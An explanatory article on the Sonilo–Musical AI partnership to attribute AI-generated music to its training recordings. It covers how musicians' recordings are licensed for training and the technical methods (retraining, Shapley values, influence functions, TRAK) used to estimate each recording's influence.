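# The Sonilo and Musical AI partnership on attribution for AI-generated music

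## What did Sonilo and Musical AI announce?

Sonilo is an American company whose AI models compose music and sound effects for video. Musical AI makes software that estimates which existing recordings shaped a piece of AI-generated music, and by how much. On 27 October 2026, Sonilo announced a partnership with Musical AI. It followed with a press release datelined San Francisco, 29 October. The headline gives the aim as ensuring that AI music "Empowers Creators and Rewards Rights Holders" (Sonilo, 2026). A rights holder owns or controls the copyright in a piece of music, and may be the musician, a record label, a publisher or a stock-music library.

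Judging from what each company sells, Sonilo probably generates the music and earns money from it, while Musical AI analyses the music and reports whose recordings influenced it, so that Sonilo can pay the right people. The headline gives no catalogue (all the recordings or compositions that one rights holder controls), method for tracing influence, formula for turning the results into payments or start date.

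Sonilo writes on its About page that nothing enters its training data without the rights holder's permission, and that licensing fees and a share of revenue go to rights holders and, through them, to artists. Sonilo can pay a music library a flat licensing fee without tracing which tracks influenced the output. A revenue share has to be divided somehow, and estimates of influence are one possible basis. If the partnership changes what anyone gets paid, it will most plausibly be through the revenue share.

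In late November 2026, the About page named Shutterstock as a source of licensed music and did not mention Musical AI. Around the same time, Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reported Sonilo's statement that it provides "attribution reporting" to help identify and compensate the rights holders who contributed. Musical AI's software is the most likely source of those reports, but Hypebot does not name the supplier.

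### Sonilo and its product

Former TikTok executives founded Sonilo, which has $11 million in funding according to Hypebot. Its chief executive is Shawn Song, and its backers include B Capital, a venture capital firm affiliated with the Boston Consulting Group. Sonilo launched in April 2026, according to its June release about version 1.1 of its model (Sonilo, 2026). The partnership with Musical AI followed about six months after the launch.

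In its May 2026 releases, Sonilo (2026) described software that analyses the timing, pacing, structure and emotional arc of a video the user uploads. The model then composes a track of exactly the same length, with beats that match particular moments and transitions and a composed ending, whereas a library track would often need to be cut or looped. Playback can begin before the whole track has rendered. The user gets several versions, picks one, and can adjust the style, mood, pacing or instruments by typing instructions.

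Users can also start from a text description instead of a video. Sonilo's text-to-music model on fal.ai, a platform where software developers rent AI models, lets users set a different style or mood for each section of a track. Sonilo's video model on the platform accepts up to 600 seconds of footage and delivers the music as a separate audio track, so an editor can turn it down under dialogue.

Song's case for starting from video is that "the information needed to score a video is already inside the video". This also makes influence harder to trace. A typed request for slow bossa nova with nylon-string guitar at least narrows down which recordings might be relevant. Someone who uploads forty seconds of a car on a mountain road gives no musical hint, so anyone tracing where the resulting music came from has to work from the audio and the model.

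Sonilo generates too much music for this to be done by hand. Much of its use comes through other companies' products, and Sonilo's *Our partners* lists several of them: ComfyUI, an open-source tool for building AI media workflows; TapNow, a video creation platform that uses Sonilo by default to add sound to uploaded video; and MFLIX, a studio that produces short vertical dramas for phones. Sonilo says, citing internal data, that ComfyUI alone sends it about 10,000 calls a day. If each call yielded one soundtrack, that would be about 3.6 million soundtracks a year.

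In May, Sonilo described all output as cleared for commercial use with no further licence. But by late November, its About page restricted the free plan to personal, non-commercial use and reserved publishing rights for the Pro, Premium and Enterprise plans and for eligible developers. This could matter to rights holders because a soundtrack that a free user makes and never publishes may bring in no revenue to share.

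In September 2026, TapNow showed the trailer for its AI film programme at an industry forum during the Venice film festival. Sonilo's *Venice 2026* reproduces the trailer's on-screen credit, "Soundtrack by Sonilo". A conventional film credit would name a composer and perhaps the players, but this one names the company that made the music model and omits the musicians whose recordings it learned from. Willingness to name them would not be enough, because of how such a model learns.

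### How a model learns from recordings

A generative music model is an AI system that produces new audio after learning patterns from many existing recordings. Those recordings are its training data, and each piece of audio it generates is an output. During training, a program converts each recording into numbers, hides or corrupts part of it, and has the model predict what belongs there. Early predictions are close to random. The program measures how far each prediction is from the real audio, then shifts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

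After enough repetitions, the parameters capture regularities such as how a piano note dies away, which chords tend to follow which, and where the snare drum usually falls in a bar. To generate something new, the model makes the same kind of prediction with no original to check against. It starts from random noise or an empty sequence and builds up audio step by step, guided by a text prompt or an analysis of a video. This is the common pattern, but Sonilo describes its model as proprietary, and the details may differ.

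Musicians usually have no borrowed passage to point to, because the model does not normally look up a recording and paste in a piece of it, as a producer does when sampling an old record. Every recording used in training also shifts the same set of parameters, so no parameter belongs to any one song, and the output doesn't come with a list of sources.

Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026), in *AI-tribution*, contrast this with a human musician's ability to cite influences. They built a tool that shows users of a generative music model the training songs most similar to their latest output, and tried it on 26 musicians, media makers and music consumers in half-hour sessions. The researchers wanted to see how people react when the output contains memorised training material, when it only resembles some training material, and when it resembles none. The tool worked, but the team staged the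 sessions because such models produce copies or near-copies too rarely for every participant to encounter one. Participants responded very warmly to the tool, and it led them to engage more deeply with the music behind their outputs.

The sample is small, but it suggests that people who make AI music would like to know where it comes from. It does not show that the songs on the list influenced the output, because similarity and influence can each occur without the other. A generated track may closely resemble a song that was never in the training data if both use a very common chord progression. A model may also have learned what brushes on a cymbal sound like from a recording that has nothing else in common with the output.

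### What attribution means

Attribution is an attempt to estimate which training recordings influenced an output, and by how much. It produces an influence score for each recording or catalogue. One natural way to define influence precisely is to ask how the output would have differed if the model had never learned from the recording. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* says the music industry would also like to know how to quantify the strength of each influence and which musical elements the model borrowed or transformed.

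A pro-rata split is a simpler way to divide the money. It ignores outputs and gives each rights holder a share equal to its share of the training data. If a library of solo piano music supplied 10,000 of a model's 100,000 training recordings, it would get 10% of the pool, whatever customers generate. Under attribution, it might get 40% of the money from a quiet piano score and almost nothing from a techno track. Water & Music lists LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide among the companies offering pro-rata splits, and Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse among those promising to track influence at the level of the model. Researchers at Sony AI are also developing technology that would let musicians and other rights holders see whether and how a generated track draws on their work.

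Attribution may well be the fairer option, but it has a difficulty that engineering can't remove, which is that influence doesn't have to add up. If the training data contains two nearly identical recordings of the same drum pattern, removing either one hardly changes the output, because the model learns the same thing from the other. Removing both makes the pattern disappear. Each recording therefore has almost no influence when judged alone, even though the two have a lot together. Anyone who wants percentages that sum to 100 has to choose a rule for such cases, and that choice will affect who gets the money.

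### Recordings and compositions

Even without AI, a piece of music often has more than one owner. In a guide for its customers, Sonilo distinguishes two layers of rights. The sound recording, often called the master, is a particular performance captured in an audio file. The composition is the underlying melody, harmony and lyrics, independent of any recording. Each has its own copyright, typically held by a label for the recording and by a songwriter or publisher for the composition.

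When a second band covers a song, it creates a new recording with a new owner, but the composition stays with the original songwriter. If both versions end up in a model's training data, the songwriter has an interest in both, while each band has an interest only in its own recording.

A model can learn from either the recording or the composition. The texture of a voice and the acoustics of a room belong to the recording, while a melody belongs to the composition and stays the same even if every instrument changes. A single influence score for an audio file therefore doesn't show how much of the influence to credit to each. Musical AI's software assesses the two separately, according to SOCAN, the Canadian society that collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers. Sonilo's soundtracks are largely instrumental background music, so most cases involve melody and harmony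 but not lyrics.

### Musical AI

Sean Power is chief executive and a co-founder of Musical AI, which raised $4.5 million in a funding round led by the venture investor Heavybit. In the funding announcement, carried by Digital Media Net, the company says its technology can work out what percentage of a generated output came from which source and is already in successful use. Power offers this as a response to people who think attribution is too costly or complex for all but the largest companies: "We have made attribution simple and turnkey." The announcement is evidence that the product exists and that investors believe in it, but neither the announcement nor the fact that the company has customers shows that the percentages are right.

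The publicity agency Rock Paper Scissors described the service in its copy of the announcement. Rights holders can monitor the use of works they own, take works down, or end their use over time. AI companies get access to licensed training data and reports they can use to monitor usage and pay rights holders on a continuing basis. Pro Sound Effects, a sound effects library, was among the first suppliers. It is a natural fit for Sonilo, which generates sound effects as well as music.

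Musical AI's origins are less clear. It may be Somms.ai under a new name, since the two have similar products and a client in common, but that doesn't prove they are the same company. Radio Facts' *Somms.ai Unveils AI Music Attribution Model for Artists* reports that Somms.ai emerged from stealth with an "AI-Generative Music Attribution Model" and that its clients included Symphonic, a distributor for independent musicians. Symphonic has also made an arrangement with Musical AI. Somms.ai's founders came from Beatport, Napster, MTV and Native Instruments, according to Jotup's *Somms.ai Brings AI Attribution for Artists and Original Works*.

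### Earlier customers and partners

Musical AI's most ambitious earlier project was with Beatoven.ai, another maker of generative music software. Music Business Worldwide's *Musical AI and Beatoven.ai to jointly launch what they claim to be* describes their December 2024 plan for what they called the first fully licensed generative AI platform to compensate rights holders. Beatoven.ai would supply the technology and train it on more than 3 million songs, loops, samples and sounds. Musical AI would handle the data licences, the attribution of outputs and the payments, and sell the finished tool to businesses, which could put their own brand on it. The partners aimed to launch in the second half of 2025 and to compensate rights holders "for every use of their repertoire". The plan is not evidence that the product launched on time, or at all.

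The same caution applies to the smaller projects. SoundBreak AI was another early customer, and it is unclear whether its product reached the public. First Rule, a company building tools for songwriters, planned to use Musical AI's platform to manage rights, track who contributed what, and handle payments. According to AI Musicpreneur, First Rule's models would imitate an individual artist's style with that artist's permission and run inside a plug-in for music production software. Attribution is much easier there, because if a model's distinctive material comes from one consenting artist, there is little doubt about whom to credit for the style. It is harder for Sonilo, whose model draws on whole catalogues by many contributors.

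Musical AI's arrangement with SourceAudio, which runs a marketplace for music datasets, was looser. AI companies could license catalogues whose owners had opted in and train on them. They could then identify the sources of their outputs and pay accordingly "if desired", according to Jaybirdcom's *SourceAudio and Musical AI Ink Strategic Partnership*. This matters to musicians because attribution is an optional extra, and an AI company can decline it and still have a valid licence to train.

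Musical AI's partnership with SOCAN, from July 2026, is the closest in time to its partnership with Sonilo. It rests on the principles that AI should use music only on an opt-in basis and that creators must receive credit and compensation when their work influences an output. Taken literally, the second principle would cover almost every recording in the training data, since each has shifted the model's parameters at least slightly. In practice, someone will have to either set a minimum level of influence or send out many tiny payments. The title of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) suggests that payment was still some way off.

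Partnerships with Musical AI can cover different services. Beatoven.ai's was to include licensing, attribution and payment. SourceAudio's customers could choose whether to have attribution, and SOCAN began with tracking and left payment for later. Sonilo negotiates at least some of its own licences, with Shutterstock in May 2026 and with Symphonic in November, so it probably did not need Musical AI to find music for it. It more likely bought reports on outputs, which would fit what Sonilo told Hypebot about attribution reporting. A further question is whether Musical AI also calculates or distributes the payments, because that decides whether a report would affect what a musician is paid.

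## How do recordings come to be licensed for training?

Sonilo has announced licences with two music suppliers: Shutterstock, a stock-media company, and Symphonic, which distributes recordings by independent artists and labels to streaming services. Each contract gives Sonilo the work of many musicians it never deals with, so whether a particular musician agreed to AI training depends on the earlier contracts through which the supplier got the music. Attribution can't fix a problem in those contracts. Musical AI might correctly report that a recording influenced a soundtrack even though the drummer on that recording never agreed to AI training.

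### From a musician to Sonilo's training data

Suppose a jazz trio releases an album through Symphonic. The pianist wrote most of the tunes, the drummer co-wrote one, and the Symphonic account is in the pianist's name. The trio needs its own agreement about who owns what, which may be only a conversation.

The pianist then accepts Symphonic's distribution contract. In the May 2026 version for its Starter plan, which costs $29.99 a year, Symphonic (2026) takes the exclusive right to distribute and sublicense the recordings on digital platforms. The pianist guarantees that everyone who performed on the recordings or contributed to the compositions has given written permission. The contract doesn't list AI training among its services. Symphonic licenses recordings for training only if the account holder has separately opted in.

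Artists make that choice through AI Dataset Licensing Enrollment, a programme that Symphonic (2026) introduced in June. Enrolling makes the pianist's catalogue eligible for deals that Symphonic evaluates and negotiates. If Symphonic makes a deal with Sonilo and the album qualifies, Sonilo can train on it. The pianist has consented to distribution and to AI licensing in general, but not necessarily to Sonilo. The other two musicians have consented only if the pianist asked them. If a label holds the account, the label chooses, and the artist may have no say unless the recording contract grants it.

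A stock library offers a shorter route. Composers supply tracks to the library, which licenses them to customers, traditionally people making videos. In May 2026, Sonilo announced that it had licensed Shutterstock's music catalogue to train its v1.0 model. Sonilo writes that the artists "have consented to its use and are compensated for it", but does not explain whether they were asked directly about AI training or had accepted general terms, perhaps years ago, that were broad enough to include it.

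Sonilo also does not disclose the price, the number of tracks or musicians, or whether composers get a single payment or a continuing share. The announcement mentions only v1.0, but Sonilo has since released version 1.1 and advertises a beta, Music 1.5, which apparently turns a user's own lyrics into songs. Sonilo needs further permission to train later models on the catalogue if the licence covers only one model. If the licence covers later models too, composers who agreed to help make background music for videos may also be helping to make songs.

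Sonilo and Symphonic announced their licence on 18 November 2026, three weeks after the partnership with Musical AI. It lets Sonilo train on recordings from participating artists and labels. Symphonic's chief executive, Jorge Brea, described it as "a direct, paid way to take part in AI music". According to Hypebot, the companies have not disclosed the financial terms or how many artists have signed up, so outsiders cannot estimate how much a typical participant will earn.

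The soundtracks Sonilo generated over the summer were not influenced by Symphonic's recordings unless Sonilo began training on them before the announcement. If an artist opts in today, their recordings can influence outputs only after Sonilo trains and releases another model, and any payment based on that influence would start even later.

### What Symphonic's artists agree to

Symphonic's general AI licensing terms give some idea of what enrolled artists accept, but it is not known whether they apply to the Sonilo deal, whose terms may be better or worse.

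Hypebot reports that, under the general terms, the artist receives 80% of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, and Symphonic keeps 20%. This is fairly generous compared with Symphonic's Starter contract, which gives artists only 70% of the income from most additional services, such as collecting money from YouTube videos that use their music, although they keep all of their streaming royalties in exchange for an annual fee. Costs are deducted before the split. If an AI company paid $1,000 for the trio's recordings and costs came to $100, the pianist would receive 80% of $900, or $720, and would have to pay the bassist and the drummer out of that.

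There is no guaranteed minimum. Symphonic warns that it may not select an artist's music for any deal, and that not every recording will suit every deal. Starter clients also can't request a payment until their account reaches $50. If that threshold applies to AI income, an artist whose music earns little elsewhere could wait years for it.

Symphonic requires artists to enrol their whole account, so the pianist can't offer the trio's album and hold back a solo record, or leave out a tune whose co-writer objects. Ditto Music's *AI music licensing program* lets artists opt in individual releases. SourceAudio, the music marketplace that works with Musical AI, lets rights holders accept or decline each deal after seeing its main terms, including the price and the intended use, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *SourceAudio Establishes the First Scalable, Fully Cleared AI Music Dataset Licensing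 Marketplace*. SourceAudio's system is much better for a musician who would license music to a video tool but not to a voice-cloning company.

Leaving the AI programme is harder than joining it, because artists can't freely opt in and out while their distribution agreement lasts. A Starter contract runs for a year and renews automatically unless one side gives notice at least 120 days before the year ends. If the pianist's contract ran to 31 January 2028 and leaving the AI programme meant leaving Symphonic, the pianist would have to give notice by about 3 October 2027. Otherwise, the contract would normally renew for another year.

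Even then, licences that Symphonic has already issued can remain in force. The reason is commercial, since an AI company would be unlikely to pay for a dataset that might shrink every month. But an artist's decision to enrol can therefore last much longer than the contract under which they made it.

Refusing to enrol is simple, but it only binds companies that ask for permission. To guard against the others, Symphonic offers its clients MusicShield, which makes changes to a recording that listeners hardly notice but that are supposed to make it much harder for an AI model to learn from the recording.

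### Can a rights holder take a recording back?

Musical AI promises rights holders more control than this. Its platform lets them "monitor, take down, and sunset usage of the works they own", according to Music Connection's *Musical A.I. is Ushering in a Secure and Fair Future*. To sunset a use is to phase it out or end it on a set date. The article also confirms that Musical AI used to be called Somms.ai.

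All of this is feasible while the recording is a file in a dataset, because Sonilo can delete the file and leave it out of the next training run. Once a model has learned from the recording, there is usually no copy inside it to delete. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, but that is expensive, and a company is unlikely to do it for one pianist. Researchers at Sony AI and elsewhere are working on unlearning, a way to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned from a given example.

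The companies that license music don't count on unlearning. Symphonic tells artists that it may not be possible to reverse the use of their music in training. Audiosocket's *Generative AI Addendum FAQ* tells the musicians who supply its library that they can opt out of future uses at any time, but that existing licences stay in place and AI companies do not retrain their models. *The AI “License” That Isn’t*, a checklist from the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, urges musicians to make sure that training rights aren't irrevocable in practice.

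A takedown therefore probably takes full effect only as old models go out of use. Sonilo replaces its models quickly, and released version 1.1 within a few months of version 1.0. If it trains each version from scratch, a withdrawn recording stops influencing the models in use once Sonilo retires the last version trained on it. If it saves money by starting each version from the previous one's parameters, some of the recording's influence carries over. Sonilo's method is not public.

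A stricter kind of sunset would put the expiry date on the model. For example, the licence could let Sonilo use any model trained on a catalogue until the end of 2029, then require Sonilo to retire it. This needs no advance in unlearning, but someone must be prepared to enforce the contract. Musical AI tracks what each work may be used for, but leaves it to others to enforce the terms, settle disputes, interpret contracts and set the royalty rate, according to *Rights & Licensing*, a guide from Popakademie, a German music school. When a rights holder clicks "take down", what Sonilo must do next depends on its licence.

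Withdrawing a recording could also cost a musician money. Suppose a pianist withdraws an album, but Sonilo keeps using a model trained on it. The album can still influence new soundtracks, and attribution software could in principle detect this. If the contract ends payments on the day of withdrawal, the pianist earns nothing from that influence. A better contract would continue the payments for as long as the model stays in use.

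### Where Musical AI gets music

Musical AI's largest known source of training data is SourceAudio. The two companies offer joint datasets that SourceAudio's clients can opt into. When they announced their partnership, SourceAudio's marketplace had more than 14 million tracks, nearly 4 million of them with vocals, and 3 million sound effects. In Jaybird's *SourceAudio and Musical AI Ink Strategic Partnership Adding Output Attribution*, SourceAudio described all the songs as cleared for both the recording and the composition.

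SourceAudio has published a revenue figure, which is one of the few public clues to what training licences pay. Its marketplace opened in May 2025 and soon generated more than $1.35 million in new annual revenue for the rights holders who opted in. Spread evenly over 14 million tracks, this is about ten cents per track per year, or $5 for an artist with fifty tracks. Actual payments would be far less even, since a track earns nothing until an AI company licenses it, and sales may have grown since. The figure still suggests that a typical independent artist shouldn't expect much from a flat fee. A share of the AI company's revenue might be worth more if the company does well.

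SourceAudio also sets conditions for its licensees. Jaybird's *SourceAudio Signs Deal with Music AI to Provide Licensed Music*, which is about a different company from Musical AI, mentions bans on directly replicating songs and on substituting synthetic data. The second ban is presumably meant to stop an AI company from licensing the music once, generating many imitations, and training its next model on those without paying again. That model would still depend heavily on the original musicians' work, but their recordings would no longer appear in its training data.

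The same recording can be licensed through more than one company. Symphonic's artists have been able to opt in to SourceAudio's marketplace since February 2026, as Jaybird's *SourceAudio Inks Deal with Symphonic, Expanding Ethical AI Licensing Opportunities for Artists* (2026) reports. Symphonic also works with Sureel, another attribution company, and has had an opt-in arrangement with Musical AI since August 2024, according to RightsTech's *Symphonic Opens Up Catalog to Train AI Models Through Musical AI Partnership* (2024). Musical AI may therefore already hold permission records for some of the recordings that Sonilo has licensed, but the companies have not confirmed this. If Sonilo received the trio's album from two suppliers, it would have to notice the duplicate and decide which supplier to pay.

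Pro Sound Effects made its deal with Musical AI in May 2025, according to AI Musicpreneur. Vitrina's *Pro Sound Effects Library Collaborates with Musical AI for Licensed Training Datasets* reports that the deal covers selected recordings from a catalogue of more than 1.2 million sounds. Consent is simpler for sound effects than for music, because a recording of an explosion has no melody, lyrics or co-writer, and often one person made it. Beatoven.ai, Musical AI's earlier partner, later trained a sound effects generator on licensed data from Pro Sound Effects, so at least part of the two companies' plan reached the public. Broadcast's *The company says it provides fairly trained generative AI cinematic sound effects* adds that every output creates revenue for the rights holders, but doesn't give an amount. Neither SourceAudio's catalogue nor that of Pro Sound Effects is known to be in Sonilo's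 training data.

Musical AI has sometimes offered music for training without a new opt-in. In November 2024 it began offering AI companies the catalogue of Kanjian, a Chinese music company, and advertised it as "fully cleared for AI applications", unlike catalogues that might need additional opt-in from rights holders (Music Business Worldwide, *Musical.AI teams up with China’s Kanjian to deliver licensed music*). The musicians may well have agreed to this in earlier contracts, but a buyer can conclude from a licence only that someone with authority over the catalogue agreed.

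In a July 2026 agreement, the Canadian collecting society SOCAN recognised Musical AI as an approved technology partner for attribution. The two will explore guidelines for using the technology, as well as tools for recording members' choices about AI. SOCAN represents more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, so it deals with compositions. The agreement supplies no music for training, and Sonilo can't rely on it as permission to train on a SOCAN member's song.

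### Who can consent for the musicians?

About a week before Sonilo announced its partnership, the American Federation of Musicians, a union whose members include session players, launched a campaign called Human Made, Human Paid. The union wants musicians to have the right to approve or reject AI uses of their performances, to be credited, and to get a share of the money when labels license recordings to AI companies. It was due to resume talks on 3 November with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records over the agreement covering session work on their recordings. Its president, Tino Gagliardi, accused the labels of "cutting working musicians out of the equation".

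The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) sets out the legal side of the union's case. A label may own the copyright in a recording without owning every right that AI training involves. The performers may have contractual rights, as well as a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, including their voice. Playing on a session does not automatically transfer those rights to the label, so the label can't license them.

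This argument is strongest where a model can imitate a recognisable person, such as a singer with a distinctive voice. It is weaker for a session drummer whose playing was one of thousands of examples from which a model learned how a snare drum sounds, because nobody would recognise the drummer in the output. Most of Sonilo's soundtracks are closer to the drummer's case, although a model that produces songs would change this. The drummer probably has a better argument about pay, because the label is selling the performance for a purpose that nobody had in mind when it set the session fee.

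The labels license recordings they own, and they present the deals as good for musicians. Robert Kyncl, chief executive of Warner Music Group, said in September that Warner's deal with Suno, an AI music company, was the start of a growing revenue stream for artists and songwriters, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026). Even if he is right, session players could get nothing, because a guitarist hired for an afternoon is usually neither the credited artist nor a songwriter. In *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, the law firm Manatt doubts that meaningful money will necessarily reach even credited artists, and recommends transparent reporting. Venable (2026), another law firm, distinguishes legal permission from ethical legitimacy and from trust in the product, and warns that a licence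 may not settle all of them. A label's licence could be valid without any session player's agreement and still fall short of what most people would understand by "the artists consented".

Symphonic mainly serves independent artists and labels, so the union's talks with the majors may not affect many of the recordings that Sonilo gets from Symphonic. The question of paying performers still arises on a smaller scale, and Symphonic leaves it to the client. Its Starter contract requires the client to pay the performers, writers and producers, and to meet any obligations under union agreements. If a third party brings a claim, the client must also cover Symphonic's losses and legal costs. A client could easily lose more in a dispute with a performer than the AI licence would bring in.

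Many independent artists would struggle to prove they can give the guarantee. Making Scene's *AI Training Royalties Are Coming* uses the example of an invented singer, Carla, who releases a song under her own name. Two other people helped write it, a producer recorded it, a rapper performs a guest verse, and the drum loop came from an online beat maker on terms that may restrict its use. Carla might own the recording, depending on her agreements with the producer and the rapper, but she can't license the whole composition alone. The Law Society of Ireland's *Music rightsholders vary in approach to AI scraping* notes that clearing one song for AI training may take several licences.

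Symphonic compares every song with a database of more than 72 million tracks, using audio fingerprinting, which recognises existing recordings from their sound. This can catch someone uploading a famous record, and perhaps an obvious sample, but it can't detect that a co-writer never signed anything. Symphonic also warns clients that licensing a beat may not give them the right to distribute a song that uses it. Licensing the song for AI training requires a further right, which a lease written before people were thinking about AI may well not mention. Ditto Music admits only artists who control all the rights in their recordings. This helps with the producer and the rapper, but Carla's co-writers still have to be dealt with separately.

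Leased beats could also distort attribution. Beat makers often lease the same beat to many artists. Suppose ten of those artists enrol their songs in an AI programme, wrongly believing that their leases allow it. The model trains on ten recordings of the beat and learns it well. If the beat then appears in a generated soundtrack, the software could correctly trace it to those recordings, but the money would go to the ten account holders, none of whom made the beat.

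## How can software trace a generated track to its training recordings?

Software can't measure a recording's influence until someone defines influence. Researchers mostly define it by comparing what a model generated with what it would have generated if that recording had not been in its training data. A European Parliament briefing (2025) compares a trained model to a deformable grid that training has pulled towards the items in the data. If one recording is removed, the grid relaxes a little around the place where that recording was pulling, and outputs generated near that place should change the most.

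If Sonilo retrained its model without one album and fed it the same video, the new soundtrack might be slower, with a cello in place of the piano. Expressing that difference as a number would require many arbitrary choices. Researchers therefore tend to keep the original track and test how well the retrained model can predict it. As in training, a program corrupts the track, has the model restore it, and measures the error, known as the loss. If the loss is higher than the original model's, the album helped the original model make music like this track.

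Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, define the influence score accordingly:

$$\tau(\hat z, z_i) = L(\hat z, \theta_{\setminus i}) - L(\hat z, \theta_0)$$

Here $\hat z$ is the output, $z_i$ is one training recording and $L$ is the loss. The full model has parameters $\theta_0$, and a model trained on everything except $z_i$ has parameters $\theta_{\setminus i}$. The score is the second model's loss on the output minus the full model's loss on the same output.

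### Why the shares don't simply add up

For example, a model trained on three catalogues, A, B and C, might generate a piano track on which its loss is 2.0. Retraining without A raises the loss to 2.6, without B to 2.3, and without C to 2.1. The increases are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which happen to total 1.0, so A gets 60% of the credit, B 30% and C 10%.

Now change one thing. A and B contain almost the same recordings, perhaps because the same albums reached the model through two suppliers.

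| Left out of training | Loss if A and B differ | Loss if A and B are near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A | 2.6 | 2.05 |
| B | 2.3 | 2.05 |
| C | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| A and B | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Leaving out A or B alone now makes little difference. The increases are 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.1 for C, so the same division gives them 25%, 25% and 50%. C's credit has risen from a tenth to half, although its effect hasn't changed and A and B together still matter nine times as much as C. Every measurement in the table is correct, but it is a mistake to treat the effects of three separate removals as shares of one total.

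The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the catalogues could be removed. If A is removed before B, the loss rises by 0.05. If A is removed after B, it rises by 0.85. The average is 0.45, and B gets the same. Assuming that removing C always adds 0.1, the shares become 45%, 45% and 10%, which looks much more sensible. But the rule requires a trained model for every combination of catalogues, which means eight models for three catalogues and more than a million for twenty.

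An influence score can also be negative. If the loss falls to 1.9 when a fourth catalogue is missing, that catalogue had been making the track harder to predict. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this happens even with recordings that resemble the output. A report in percentages needs a rule for negative scores, such as counting them as zero, which most rights holders would presumably prefer to owing money.

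The effect of removing a single recording may be too small to distinguish from chance. Two training runs on identical data end with slightly different parameters, so the loss changes slightly even when no recording is removed. The effect is harder to detect in a large training set because other recordings can usually make up for the missing one. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) retrained an image model without a random 40% of its training images, and it generated strikingly similar images. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reports that MIT researchers have named a related problem "attribution decay".

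### The cost of retraining

The most direct method is to retrain the model once for every recording, leaving out a different one each time. Choi and colleagues trained their model on about 115,000 tracks, or 4,356 hours of music. If each run took a day, retraining it 115,000 times would take about 315 years on the same machines, and Sonilo releases a new model every few months. *Computational Copyright* (2023), which proposes a royalty system for AI music modelled on YouTube's Content ID, also rejects retraining as infeasible.

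Leaving out whole catalogues, which *Guda* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) calls leave-one-group-out retraining, is far more manageable than leaving out single recordings. Sonilo has named two suppliers of training music, so it could train one extra model without Shutterstock's catalogue and another without Symphonic's. It could then measure both models' loss on any soundtrack, with no further training until the next release. This would roughly triple the training cost, but it would directly test how the model would differ without each supplier's catalogue.

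Retraining a model without Symphonic's recordings would not divide Symphonic's share among its artists, because each artist is a separate group that needs another retrained model. Murata and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of removing a group by making a trained model unlearn it instead of retraining from scratch. Some kind of estimate is unavoidable for a trio whose album is one of thousands.

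### Influence functions

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the result of retraining. It does this by comparing gradients. The gradient for a piece of audio lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss on that audio would rise if the parameter increased slightly. Training on a recording moves the parameters in the direction opposite to its gradient. If the recording and the output have similar gradients, training on the recording also lowered the loss on the output, and leaving it out would have raised that loss.

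The estimate is

$$\tau(\hat z, z_i) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g(\hat z)^\top H^{-1} g(z_i)$$

where $g$ is a gradient, $N$ is the number of training recordings, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table that describes how firmly the training data as a whole holds the parameters in place. The formula multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, after scaling down the directions in which the parameters would hardly move.

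A toy model with two parameters shows why the scaling matters. The output's gradient is (3, 1), recording A's is (2, 0) and recording B's is (0, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 2. If the rest of the training data constrains the first parameter four times as strongly as the second, scaling reduces A's score to 6/4, or 1.5, while B's stays at 2, so B now ranks higher. Very loosely, the model could have learned A's snare pattern from thousands of other recordings, but B was one of the few sources for an unusual way of playing the brushes.

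Real models are too large for this calculation. The larger version of MusicGen, an openly available music model that Han, Liu and colleagues studied, has 3.3 billion trainable parameters. Its Hessian would have about 10 billion billion entries, so software has to approximate it or leave it out. GradDot, the crudest version, leaves it out and just multiplies the gradients. A recording with very large gradients can then score highly for almost any output, so some methods divide by the size of the gradients to limit this. The theory also assumes that training has settled at a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss, which large models may never quite reach.

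As far as Choi and colleagues know, Deng and colleagues were the first to try influence functions on music generation. Deng's model was trained on about 200 hours of virtuoso piano playing, a smaller and more uniform collection than a stock library that covers every genre.

### TRAK

TRAK is a cheaper relative of the influence function. It computes a gradient for every training recording, then uses random numbers to compress each gradient from billions of entries to a few thousand. This sounds reckless, but random compression roughly preserves the angles between long lists of numbers, and the angles hold most of the information that the method needs. From the compressed gradients, TRAK builds a small stand-in for the Hessian:

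$$\tau(\hat z, z_i) \approx \phi(\hat z)^\top \left(\Phi^\top \Phi + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \phi(z_i)$$

Here $\phi$ is a compressed gradient, $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all the recordings, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula leaves out a correction for how well the model already predicts each recording. To reduce the effect of chance, TRAK can repeat the procedure with several trained models and average the scores.

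Full gradients for 115,000 recordings and 3.3 billion parameters would fill about 1.5 million gigabytes. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces the total to about two gigabytes. The software also does most of the work only once per model. When a new soundtrack arrives, it computes and compresses one gradient, then compares it with the stored ones. Sonilo could plausibly do this for every soundtrack.

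Influence functions and TRAK both need what researchers call white-box access: the model's parameters, its exact loss function and the training recordings. An outside company such as Musical AI could get this access only if Sonilo shared the model or ran Musical AI's software on its own machines. Many AI companies would hesitate to share a model, since its parameters are their product.

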